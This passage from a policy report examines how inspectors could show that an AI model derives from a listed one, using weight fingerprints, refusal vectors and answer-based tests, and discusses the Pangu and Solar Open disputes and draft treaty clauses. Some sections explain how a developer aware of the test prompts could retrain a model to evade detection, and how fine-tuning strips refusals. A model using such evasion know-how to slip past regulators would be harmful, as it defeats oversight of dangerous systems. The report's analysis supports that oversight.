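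Tang and colleagues therefore compare how the activations change from one layer to the next. Write h₀ for the activations before the first layer and hₗ for those after layer l, taken at the last token of a text. For each text and layer they calculate three numbers:

ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ ÷ ‖hₗ‖

δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁

eₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

The first is the size of the layer's change relative to its input, δ is how that size differs from the previous layer's, and e is the total distance from the start. All three depend only on lengths, which reordering can't alter. Tang and colleagues then subtract each layer's average over the 200 texts, leaving only the differences in how the model treats the texts, and put the three numbers on a common scale. The final score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' results, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a match.

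The test covered 56 models in seven families, including fine-tuned, quantised and merged versions. Comparing 14 of them with all the others gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, and the method classified every one correctly. The 672 correct rejections are weaker evidence than they might seem, because seven families can form only 21 different pairs, and each pair of families appears many times with slightly different models.

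### Tests that yield a p-value

Someone using a similarity score has to decide how high it must be to indicate descent. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a p-value, the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if the two models had started from separate random weights.

Their method makes use of the arbitrary order of the units. Ordinary training treats all units alike, so M's units could just as easily have ended up in any other order. An unrelated model has no reason to match the actual order better than a shuffled one, whereas a descendant inherits it. The inspector makes T shuffled copies of M, measures how similar the suspect model is to M and to each copy, and calculates:

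p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to the suspect as M is) ÷ (T + 1)

With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and an unrelated model gets it 1% of the time. That 1% rate depends only on assumptions about how M's developer trained M, so the inspector doesn't have to trust the suspect model's maker. The maker could hide a real match but couldn't create a false one.

Very small p-values would need an enormous number of copies, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a shortcut. For each layer, they pair every unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, then check whether the pairing follows the original order. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle, and a standard formula gives the p-value. They combine the layers by Fisher's method:

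X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₗ)

For a model with 32 layers, X averages 64 if the models are unrelated. If every layer had a p-value of 0.01, X would be about 295, which would almost never happen by chance. So moderate evidence from each layer adds up to very strong evidence that the models are related.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. The tests detected all 69 related pairs, including those involving Llemma, and many of the p-values were too small for the computer to store. The tests also linked Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

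Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version of their test to handle models whose units have been reordered after training. In many models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights. The test pairs the units of one model with those of the other twice, using the activations from a different set each time. If the models are related, the two pairings agree, whatever the order of the units. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values should be. It also works on pruned models. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model the smaller model's layers came from.

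An inspector sets the false positive rate by choosing a cut-off, and flagging every p-value below 0.05 will wrongly flag about one unrelated model in twenty. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages with four tests. One of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which would be a false match at that cut-off, though a value that low is unsurprising among 16 results. A much stricter cut-off would avoid most such errors and miss few real descendants, because their p-values were far lower.

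### Refusal vectors

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, look at how a model reacts to dangerous requests. They give it a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average each layer's activations over each set, and take the difference:

rₗ = (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts) ÷ length of that difference

The inspector averages rₗ over the middle layers to get each model's refusal vector, then compares two models by the cosine similarity of their vectors. The vectors must have the same number of entries, so this method can't compare models of different widths.

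Eight independently trained models had similarities close to zero. Xu and Sheng then correctly assigned all 76 derivatives they tested to one of six base families. These included quantised, fine-tuned and merged models and adapters, but no pruned or distilled models. In a separate comparison, a pruned Llama model had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other Llama derivatives, and a distilled one had similarities between 0.53 and 0.63.

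Choosing the nearest of six families is also much easier than deciding whether a model belongs to any of them. Xu and Sheng report that REEF, too, scored 100% when the task was only to choose a family, but it classified every unrelated pair as related in Tang and colleagues' test. Xu and Sheng suggest rejecting any model whose best similarity is below 0.2, which would have excluded all the unrelated models they tried.

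The similarity fell to about 0.5 in tests on two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. That is still far above the level for unrelated models, but the fingerprint is weakest on the kind of fine-tune that most worries regulators.

The table gives the similarity scores from the three methods that produce one. Their scales differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| | Chen and colleagues (spectral) | Tang and colleagues (changes across layers) | Xu and Sheng (refusal vectors) |
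|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | 0.03–0.62 | 0.25 on average | Near 0 |
| After fine-tuning | At least 0.997 | 0.9996 on average | 0.68–0.93 |
| After quantisation | 1.000 | 0.88 on average | 0.97–0.99 |
| After merging | 1.000 | 0.81 on average | 0.67–0.79 |
| After pruning | 1.000 | 0.91 on average | About 0.3 |

The pruning results come from very different kinds of pruning. Chen and colleagues set 10% to 30% of individual weights to zero, which leaves the matrices the same size. Tang and colleagues used models that other researchers had cut from 7 billion parameters to 2.7 or 1.3 billion, which is a much harder test.

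### The claim about Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in each attention matrix and compared how that spread varied across layers in different models. For Pangu and Qwen, the correlations for the four types of attention matrix were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models tested fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

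Unlike Qwen2.5 14B, Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had converted Qwen2.5 14B into a mixture-of-experts model and then trained it further. They pointed out that Alibaba had openly made an earlier mixture-of-experts model this way, and that that model's curves still resembled its parent's. Zhang (2025) reported further evidence, a leftover notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

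Huawei's research lab denied the claim on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said it had not built the model by further training another manufacturer's. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. That would explain the copyright notice, which is evidence about the code, not the weights.

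The correlation is harder to assess because the scale of later results is unclear. Chen and colleagues applied the same measure to their 27 pairs of models from different developers, and five scored above Pangu's 0.927. But they reported their results on a scale from 0 to 1. If they converted the correlations by mapping −1 to 0, Pangu's figure would become 0.964, which none of the 27 pairs reached. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 still scored higher, at 0.984, although neither is a fine-tune of the other. High scores can therefore arise without descent, at least between models from the same developer. The curves also have only a few dozen points each, so they leave out nearly all the information in the weights.

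Nobody with authority over the two companies appears to have ruled on the claim. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it. The correlation was a good reason to investigate but not proof. Because both models' weights are public, anyone can run a stronger test, such as Zhu and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison, which doesn't require the models to have the same architecture.

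### The dispute over Solar Open

South Korea's government funds a competition to develop domestic AI models, which entrants must train from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of a Korean start-up, claimed that one entrant, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' layer normalisation weights.

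That sounds damning next to the 0.034 that unrelated models average, but these weights are unusual. They are a small set of factors that scale the activations, and developers normally start them all at 1 instead of at random numbers. Two unrelated models therefore begin with identical normalisation weights, and if the factors stay mostly positive, the two lists still point in roughly the same direction after training. If they vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of s times that average, the expected cosine similarity is

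1 ÷ (1 + s²)

An s of just 0.18 gives 96.8%. Two models with no common history could easily produce Ko's figure, so it was very weak evidence of descent.

Upstage responded the next day with a public session in Seoul. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, denied that the company had copied and fine-tuned a Chinese model, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Kim presented training logs, experimental data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), KoreaTechDesk reports. These are much better evidence than a similarity score, because a continuous series of checkpoints that begins with random weights is hard to reconcile with a copied starting point. The dispute also involved code, as in the Pangu case. Digital Today reports that Upstage had reused parts of an open-source codebase for running the model and corrected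 the licence notice.

The dispute ended quickly. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* quoted praise for "a clean resolution over the past two days". Upstage's public presentation of its records seems to have settled the matter, rather than a formal finding by an official body. According to AI Scroll's *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier*, Upstage was still in the competition after two of the five entrants were eliminated that month.

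### Limits on what an inspector can establish

All these methods require access to the weights of both models. Access is easy for an open-weight model, but a company that sells only its model's answers would have to cooperate, or a regulator would need the power to compel it. Without the weights, an inspector can examine only the model's answers.

The inspector doesn't need both models at the same time, however. Tang and colleagues' fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, even for a model with a trillion parameters, so a regulator could record M's fingerprint when it lists M, without keeping a copy of the weights. The regulator would have to choose the test texts itself and keep them secret. Xu and Sheng propose a cryptographic method that would let an owner prove that a published fingerprint came from its private weights without revealing them, but so far the method is theoretical.

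A match also doesn't show which model came first. Zhu and colleagues' tests give the same result for a parent and its fine-tune as for two fine-tunes of a common ancestor. If a government listed Composer 2, which Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, every other fine-tune of Kimi K2.5 would probably match it, though their makers never had access to Cursor's weights. An inspector who also has the base model could subtract its weights from both models' weights and check whether the remaining changes are similar. Release dates and training records would also help. For a merge such as D, a match with M also doesn't show how much of D came from M. Chen and colleagues' merge of two Qwen derivatives scored 1.000 against both parents and their common base.

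Distillation leaves no such trace if the student starts from random weights. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a student and its teacher as independent in that case, so no test of shared weights would link C to M, however closely C imitated M. If the student starts from another model, a comparison of weights identifies that model instead. Chen and colleagues compared one of DeepSeek's R1 students with the Qwen model it started from and got 0.999. That result correctly identifies the student's descent from Qwen but does not show that it learned from R1.

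Finally, an owner may try to hide that a model descends from another. Tang and colleagues simulated an opponent who knew their method and trained a model to avoid detection, but did not know the inspector's test texts. The similarity on those texts stayed above the cut-off, and stronger attempts to lower it damaged the model's performance. They tested only two fairly small models, and they say that more capable opponents need further study. Failing to find a match is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, particularly if the maker had a reason to hide the model's descent and refuses to show how training began.

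## Can descent be shown from a model's answers alone?

An inspector who can't get a suspect model's weights can still send it prompts and read the answers, as its customers do. The inspector usually knows much more about the listed model, M, because M's developer cooperates or its weights are public. To test for descent, the inspector checks whether the suspect's answers resemble M's more closely than an unrelated model's would.

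### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest test counts how often two models continue a sentence with the same token. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) used unfinished sentences that a model could continue in several ways, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". Sentences with one obvious continuation are useless because nearly every model continues them the same way.

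An agreement rate means little by itself. Among 57 small pre-trained models, pairs agreed on 33% of prompts on average, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 agreed on 64%. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also measure how often the suspect agrees with controls, which are comparable models that are clearly not its ancestors. They infer descent only if the suspect agrees with M more often than with every control, by more than chance would explain.

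Suppose an inspector sends 1,000 prompts to the suspect, M and three controls. The suspect matches M on 520 prompts and the controls on 450, 380 and 330. For each control, the inspector calculates

z = (a − b) ÷ √(2 × c × (1 − c) ÷ T)

where a is the suspect's rate of agreement with M, b is its rate with the control, c is the average of the two, and T is the number of prompts. For the closest control, z is 0.07 ÷ 0.0224, or about 3.1. If the suspect were really no closer to M than to that control, a gap this large would occur with a probability of about 0.0009. The other two controls give far smaller p-values. Since every extra comparison is another chance of error, the limits are stricter than usual for all but the largest p-value. With three controls, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 3, the next below 0.05 ÷ 2 and the largest below 0.05. All three pass, so the test reports that the suspect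 descends from M.

The inspector has shown only that the suspect is closer to M than to three other models. If its real parent is a model similar to M that the inspector left out, the test may wrongly report M as the parent. So the choice of controls matters. With only four controls picked at random, more than 90% of the test's reports on one varied set of models were wrong.

Using more prompts doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the suspect matches M on 48% of prompts and the closest control on 45%. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value is 0.09 and the test is negative. With 3,000 prompts and the same rates, the p-value falls to 0.01 and the test is positive for descent. The larger sample shows that the difference is real, but not that descent caused it. In the experiments, longer tests found more descendants, but a smaller share of their positive results were correct. With 3,000 prompts per model,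 the test found 80–90% of descendants, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct.

Those experiments sent plain text to every model. Commercial services usually add chat formatting and often hidden instructions, either of which can change the next token. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) repeated the test using each model's recommended interface. With a cut-off that classed at most 1% of unrelated pairs as related, the test found 19% of related pairs, compared with 82% when every model received plain text.

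### Choosing more revealing questions

Zhang and colleagues instead propose Stemma, a method that uses multiple-choice questions so that the wording of an answer doesn't matter. From 3,000 questions in MMLU, a public exam for AI models, they select 40 for which M usually chooses the same wrong option, even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model seldom chooses it. Correct answers are weak evidence of descent because other good models also give them. Scholars of old manuscripts similarly work out which copy came from which by tracing the variations that copyists passed on.

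The inspector asks the suspect model each question four times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and counts how many of the 160 answers match M's wrong choice. In one illustration, a model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 7B chose the same answer as its parent on 39 of 40 selected questions, and an unrelated model did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the fine-tuned model matched the parent on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

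Across 56 models, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues also varied the models' setup without altering their weights, by adding instructions, making the models play a role, inserting retrieved documents or changing how the software picks tokens. Stemma still found 93.5% of related pairs. An inspector could therefore probably tell that a product such as E runs on M by examining its answers, provided that E passes the inspector's questions to M. A product with a router might send them to a cheaper model instead.

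*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts constructed by computer search. Each prompt is an instruction to produce a random word, followed by a string of tokens that a program has adjusted until M is slightly more likely to produce one of two particular words than the other. The difference has to be slight so that an unrelated model could easily be more likely to produce the other word. The inspector sends each of 300 prompts to the suspect 100 times, notes which of the two words it produces more often, and compares the 300 results with M's. The cut-off for inferring descent depends on how often unrelated models match M. If they match on 50% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, a cut-off three standard deviations above the average would be 62%.

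Hu and colleagues tested this method on five base models and about 700 fine-tuned or quantised variants. It identified between 81% and 98% of descendants from answers alone, depending on the base model and the type of change, with false positive rates of at most 1.5%. Most of the fine-tuned models it missed had lost much of their general ability. Zhang and colleagues found only 7% of related pairs with the same method, but they used a third of the prompts and a fifth of the search steps to save computing time, so their result is not a fair test of the full version.

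The maker of a derived model may also try to evade detection. Hu and colleagues found that someone who knew their exact prompts could retrain a model to escape detection entirely, but someone who knew only the general method almost always failed. Inspectors should therefore keep their prompts secret, which is difficult because the operator of a suspected model can log every prompt sent to it. Stemma's questions come from a public exam, so someone could train a model to answer that exam differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions.

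### Sets of possible ancestors

A model can have several ancestors, and an inspector may have dozens of candidates. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore returns a set of possible ancestors instead of a decision about a single candidate.

The procedure measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's. If the closest candidate is significantly closer than the pool's average, it goes into the set, and the test repeats with the remaining candidates until none stands out. To judge significance, the procedure shuffles the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt, repeats this 1,000 times, and counts how often a shuffled pool contains a candidate that stands out as much as the real one did.

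Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows without limit,

Pr(the set contains every true ancestor in the pool) ≥ 1 − α

where α is an error rate that the inspector chooses. With α at 5% and two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average.

This guarantee limits missed ancestors but not false ones, so a set containing the whole pool would satisfy it. A second theorem guarantees that the set will very probably be exactly right, but only if every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate by a clear margin.

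The guarantee also requires the inspector to choose many prompts independently. Qiu and colleagues used 100,000, and their results levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000. More importantly, their proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. A parent and a grandparent both meet that definition only if they are equally close, but Qiu and colleagues found that similarity declines with each generation. Strictly, then, the proof covers only the closest ancestor, and the evidence for grandparents is experimental. If the pool contains no ancestor, the definition still counts the closest candidate as one.

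The procedure treats unrelated candidates as about equally distant from the suspect. If one of them resembles the suspect more than the others do, for a reason other than descent, the procedure will add it to the set.

Qiu and colleagues also propose using the p-value from the first round as a "non-infringement score". It averaged above 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestor and close to zero when it contained one. But a high score shows only that no candidate stood out, which could also happen if the real ancestor was missing from the pool or if further training had erased the resemblance.

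### Models that learned from the same text

Shared training data is an important reason unrelated models resemble each other. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 models from nine families and compared the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest. Their similarity score is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged over the prompts. Two lists that share 10 tokens score 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. The main version takes its lists from a late layer inside the model, which requires access to the weights. A version that used only the top five tokens of the final output separated related from unrelated models about as well.

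| Relationship | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.48 |
| A fine-tuned model and its starting model | 0.39 |
| Same family, different size | 0.38 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 |

The first row covers three pairs of Pythia models, a research series whose members learned from the same text in the same order. Although these models had separate starting weights, they were on average more similar to each other than the fine-tuned models were to their parents. The second row also covers only three pairs, all involving students of DeepSeek's R1 that DeepSeek had changed considerably through fine-tuning. Lighter fine-tuning preserves much more similarity. For example, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.81 against its official instruction-tuned version.

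The resemblance also appeared between models from different developers. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia with other models trained on the same public dataset, the Pile, after subtracting the overlap expected from shared vocabulary. Pythia's similarity to RWKV, which has a very different architecture, was 0.43. Its similarity to Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another organisation and divides text into tokens differently, was 0.35. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15. In two Pythia models, the resemblance was already clear after 0.7% of training, when they could answer almost none of the factual prompts, so shared knowledge cannot explain it.

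The best control for a test of descent from M would be an independent model trained on M's data. If the suspect were no closer to M than to that control, shared data could explain its similarity to M. But most developers keep their training data secret, so an inspector will rarely know which models are good controls, and may not find any.

### The teacher or the starting model?

Each of R1's students has both a teacher, R1, and a starting model from the Qwen or Llama family. Wu and colleagues compared five of these students with 33 candidate models, which included the starting models but not R1.

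| Student of R1 | Closest candidate | Second closest | Rank of the true starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct (0.58) | Qwen2.5 32B (0.57) | 2 |
| Qwen 14B | R1's Qwen 32B student (0.47) | Qwen2.5 14B (0.46) | 2 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5 Math 7B (0.31) | R1's Qwen 14B student (0.24) | 1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B (0.27) | Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B (0.26) | 2 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (0.32) | Llama 3.1 8B (0.29) | 2 |

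The true starting model ranked first in one of the five cases and second in the other four. The test can therefore narrow the search to a few close relatives, but an inspector who took the closest match to be the starting model would usually have been wrong.

To look for the teacher's influence, Wu and colleagues compared the answers of DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, with those of 13 other models. Two Qwen3 models agreed with it most often, on 86% of prompts. R1's students agreed on 77–85%, and as a group they did not clearly stand out from the other models (p = 0.13). The one sign of the teacher's influence was that Llama 3.1 8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 69% of prompts, while the student DeepSeek made from it agreed on 79%.

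That ten-point shift is only suggestive. It comes from one student, and V3 is closely related to the teacher but isn't the teacher itself. Wu and colleagues could also see the shift only because they knew the starting model and could compare the student with it. An inspector who saw only the student's 79% would have had no reason to single it out, since Qwen2.5 7B scored 83%.

Stemma's results don't show that it can find teachers either. Six of its seven groups include a distilled model, but Zhang and colleagues group these models by the model each started from and count a match with that group as correct. C started from random weights, so it has no starting model to find. An inspector would have to detect M's influence directly, and these experiments did not isolate a student like C.

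More targeted methods may do better. Wu and colleagues mention watermarks and detectors that test one suspected teacher against one suspected student. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern that M's developer adds to M's choice of words, and a student trained on enough of that text may reproduce it. The watermark can help only if the developer added it before anyone collected the answers. For a hosted model, account records are probably more direct evidence of distillation than any resemblance between answers.

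### False positives among 2 million models

Suppose a regulator tests 2 million models, of which 10,000 descend from M, and the test finds 95% of the descendants. The number of false reports depends on how the test performs on the other 1,990,000 models.

| False positive rate | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,900 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 1,990 | 83% |
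| 0.01% | 9,500 | 199 | 98% |

Only 0.5% of the models in this search have a parent among the candidates, so two-thirds of the reports from a test with a 1% false positive rate would be wrong. In Nikolić and colleagues' work, 90–95% of reports were correct, but that rate would not carry over here. In the larger of their two sets, 72% of the models had a parent among the candidates.

A false positive rate as low as 0.01% is also hard to demonstrate. If a test makes no errors in n independent comparisons, one can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing a rate of 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 independent comparisons without an error. Zhang and colleagues had 672 unrelated pairs, so their 1% cut-off allowed six false matches. Those pairs came from only seven groups of models, so they were far from independent.

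Hu and colleagues set their cut-off by assuming that the scores of unrelated models follow a bell curve. If so, an inspector could reach a false-positive rate of 0.01% by raising the cut-off to 3.7 standard deviations. But a few hundred unrelated models give little evidence of how often such high scores occur, and a model that shares most of M's training data could score much higher than the curve predicts.

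Requiring two different tests to agree would help less than it seems. Two tests that each have a 1% false positive rate would have a joint rate of 0.01% if their errors were independent, but a model trained on M's data may well produce false positives on both.

Longer lists make false matches more likely. If a regulator compares a model with 50 unrelated listed models, and each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, methods that checked candidates one at a time wrongly linked more models to an ancestor as the pool grew.

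### A reason to inspect

The same test is much more useful when an inspector already has good grounds for suspicion. Suppose that earlier evidence, such as a leaked document or unusual account activity, gives each of 1,000 suspect models a 20% chance of descending from M. A test that finds 95% of descendants with a 1% false positive rate would produce 190 true reports and 8 false ones, so about 96% of its reports would be correct. The earlier evidence should be of a different kind from the test's, because an inspector who suspected these models for sounding like M would partly be counting the same evidence twice.

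For open-weight models, even a fairly unreliable test can be a useful first filter, because the inspector can download the weights of any model the test flags and compare them with M's. Stemma's check takes 38 seconds on one chip, not counting the time to load the model. Testing 2 million models at that speed would take about 21,000 chip-hours, which a government could afford.

If the weights are secret, a match between two models' answers is a reasonable ground for demanding access to the weights or to training records. The burden on an innocent developer is fairly small if it has kept early checkpoints. Upstage used its early checkpoints to answer the claim that it had copied a Chinese model.

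A match alone should not support a finding of breach. Zhang and colleagues write that Stemma's scores should not be the only basis for enforcement. Even a correct match between answers, like a match between weights, doesn't show which model came first. If the model was distilled, a match is more likely to identify its starting model than its teacher. An inspector shouldn't clear a suspect model because a test found nothing. At the 1% cut-off, Stemma missed about 12% of related pairs, although nobody in that experiment was trying to hide them.

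## How could a treaty annex define the derived systems it covers?

No AI treaty now in force lists models in an annex. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights has no such list, and it needs five ratifications to take effect, including three by Council members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September only to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss how to notify each other of incidents, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Drafters therefore have only proposals and other regimes to work from.

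### Further training and distillation in treaty proposals

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The articles limit training runs instead of listing models, and count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training runs.

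The draft bans any run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training here includes all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report it first and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. MIRI kept the same figures in its *Summary* (2026).

Scher and colleagues set the lower limit for post-training with existing models in mind. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using those weights, but their draft is meant to prevent large modifications.

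For M, the MIRI limit of 10^23 FLOP allows about 33 billion tokens of further training, or 0.33% of the original amount. An outsider in the EU could do a hundred times as much before becoming a provider. Because the MIRI limit is fixed, it allows far more data on a small model, about 3.3 trillion tokens for one with 5 billion parameters. Being stricter on larger models suits a treaty meant to hold back the most capable ones.

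Under this draft, F would be illegal because its further training is 120 times the limit. C would need approval. A falls below the reporting threshold, and the makers of B, D and E did no training that the draft would count.

No article of the draft mentions distillation. M could lawfully generate C's training data, because the draft lets people keep running old models under monitoring. But C's developer would have to show inspectors all the data and code in advance, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The body that maintains the list could therefore prohibit distillation by leaving it off.

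This control fails for students that take less compute to train. By the earlier estimate of 4 billion tokens, DeepSeek needed about 8×10^20 FLOP for one training pass on its 32-billion-parameter student of R1. That is less than a tenth of the reporting threshold, so the draft would miss one of the best-documented cases of distillation.

The draft also has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Outside monitored facilities, it allows clusters with the computing power of up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Its owner could train M with slightly fewer operations than that each week and pass the post-training limit within three months without reporting anything. Inspectors might treat the series as a single run, but the draft should make that rule explicit.

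*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give thresholds. The four are the MIRI draft and proposals by Miotti, by Aguirre, and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs.

| | Ban above | Licensing or monitoring above | Separate rule for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None |
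| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Regulated |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None |

The comparison has no category for distillation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also proposes a compute threshold, but this one would trigger audits by a network of AI safety institutes, which could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

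### Four model clauses

The following clauses are illustrations. No treaty or proposal contains them.

A treaty annex could use one of four clauses to define what it covers. Clause 1 covers only the listed model, M. Clause 2 covers M and anything derived from it. Clause 3 covers M and any system derived from it whose further training used more than one third of M's training compute, or which completes at least 50% of the reference tasks. Clause 4 covers M and any system derived from it, unless the holder shows that the system completes less than 50% of the reference tasks.

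In clauses 2 to 4, "derived" includes students distilled from M and products that run on it.

To count a clause's mistakes, we need to know what governments want to control and what each system can do. Suppose, as before, that governments listed M because it completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and that they want to control anything derived from M that can complete at least half. (If they set the threshold at M's own score, a quantised copy could fall below it by losing a point or two.) Suppose also that thorough testing would show that A completes 60% of the tasks, B 58%, C 20%, D 30%, E 70% and F 75%. The annex should then cover A, B, E and F, but not C or D.

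| | Systems covered | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | None of the six | 4 | 0 |
| Clause 2 | All six | 0 | 2 |
| Clause 3, before testing | F | 3 | 0 |
| Clause 3, after accurate testing | A, B, E, F | 0 | 0 |
| Clause 4, before testing | All six | 0 | 2 |
| Clause 4, after accurate testing | A, B, E, F | 0 | 0 |

Clauses 3 and 4 give the same result once every system has been tested, because the test defines the right answer. Until then, clause 3 leaves A, B and E off the list, while clause 4 keeps C and D on it, so the delay burdens their makers. If D's maker is a hobbyist who can't afford the tests, D may stay on the list permanently.

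The count depends on the assumed scores. If C's developer had collected M's answers to hacking problems and C scored 55%, clause 1 would miss five systems, and clause 3 would miss four before testing. Clauses 2 and 4 would each wrongly cover one system, D. Six examples also can't show how much harmless work a broad clause would burden.

A simple calculation helps with the choice of default. Let p be the chance that an untested derivative is dangerous, h the harm from missing a dangerous one, and c the cost of controlling a harmless one. Covering it is better when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, or

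p > c ÷ (c + h)

If h is 50 times c, covering untested derivatives makes sense when more than about 2% of them are dangerous. If h is four times c, the threshold rises to 20%. The value of c is low for a duty to notify an inspectorate and high for a licence requirement.

The value of p is much higher for quantised copies than for distilled students, many of which learned only harmless tasks. A drafter could therefore presume that anything built from M's weights or running on them is covered, but cover a distilled student only after it reaches the capability threshold. In the example, the only error under this hybrid rule before testing would be the coverage of D.

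### The EU procedure for contesting a presumption

The EU already applies a presumption of this kind to models above 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that wants to contest the classification submits its arguments when it notifies the Commission that the model has met or will meet the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof and must supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises adding anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, training methods and expected use of tools. It then decides whether the arguments are well enough supported to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, which would count against F because its compute is more than four times the threshold.

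The provider's duties continue while it contests the classification. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision. Before a rejection, the provider can see a draft of the decision, respond to it and consult the file. The guidelines mention no deadline for the Commission in this procedure, so a slow decision burdens the provider but not the regulator. A treaty that used clause 4 should set a deadline.

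A provider can't get its model removed from the list by arguing that added filters or refusal training keep it from posing systemic risk, although such measures count towards the provider's separate duty to reduce risks. A treaty should copy this rule because fine-tuning can remove refusals cheaply.

Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong. For a list of dangerous models, a new scaffold that doubled a cleared model's hacking score should count as such a change.

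If the Commission has designated a model individually, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

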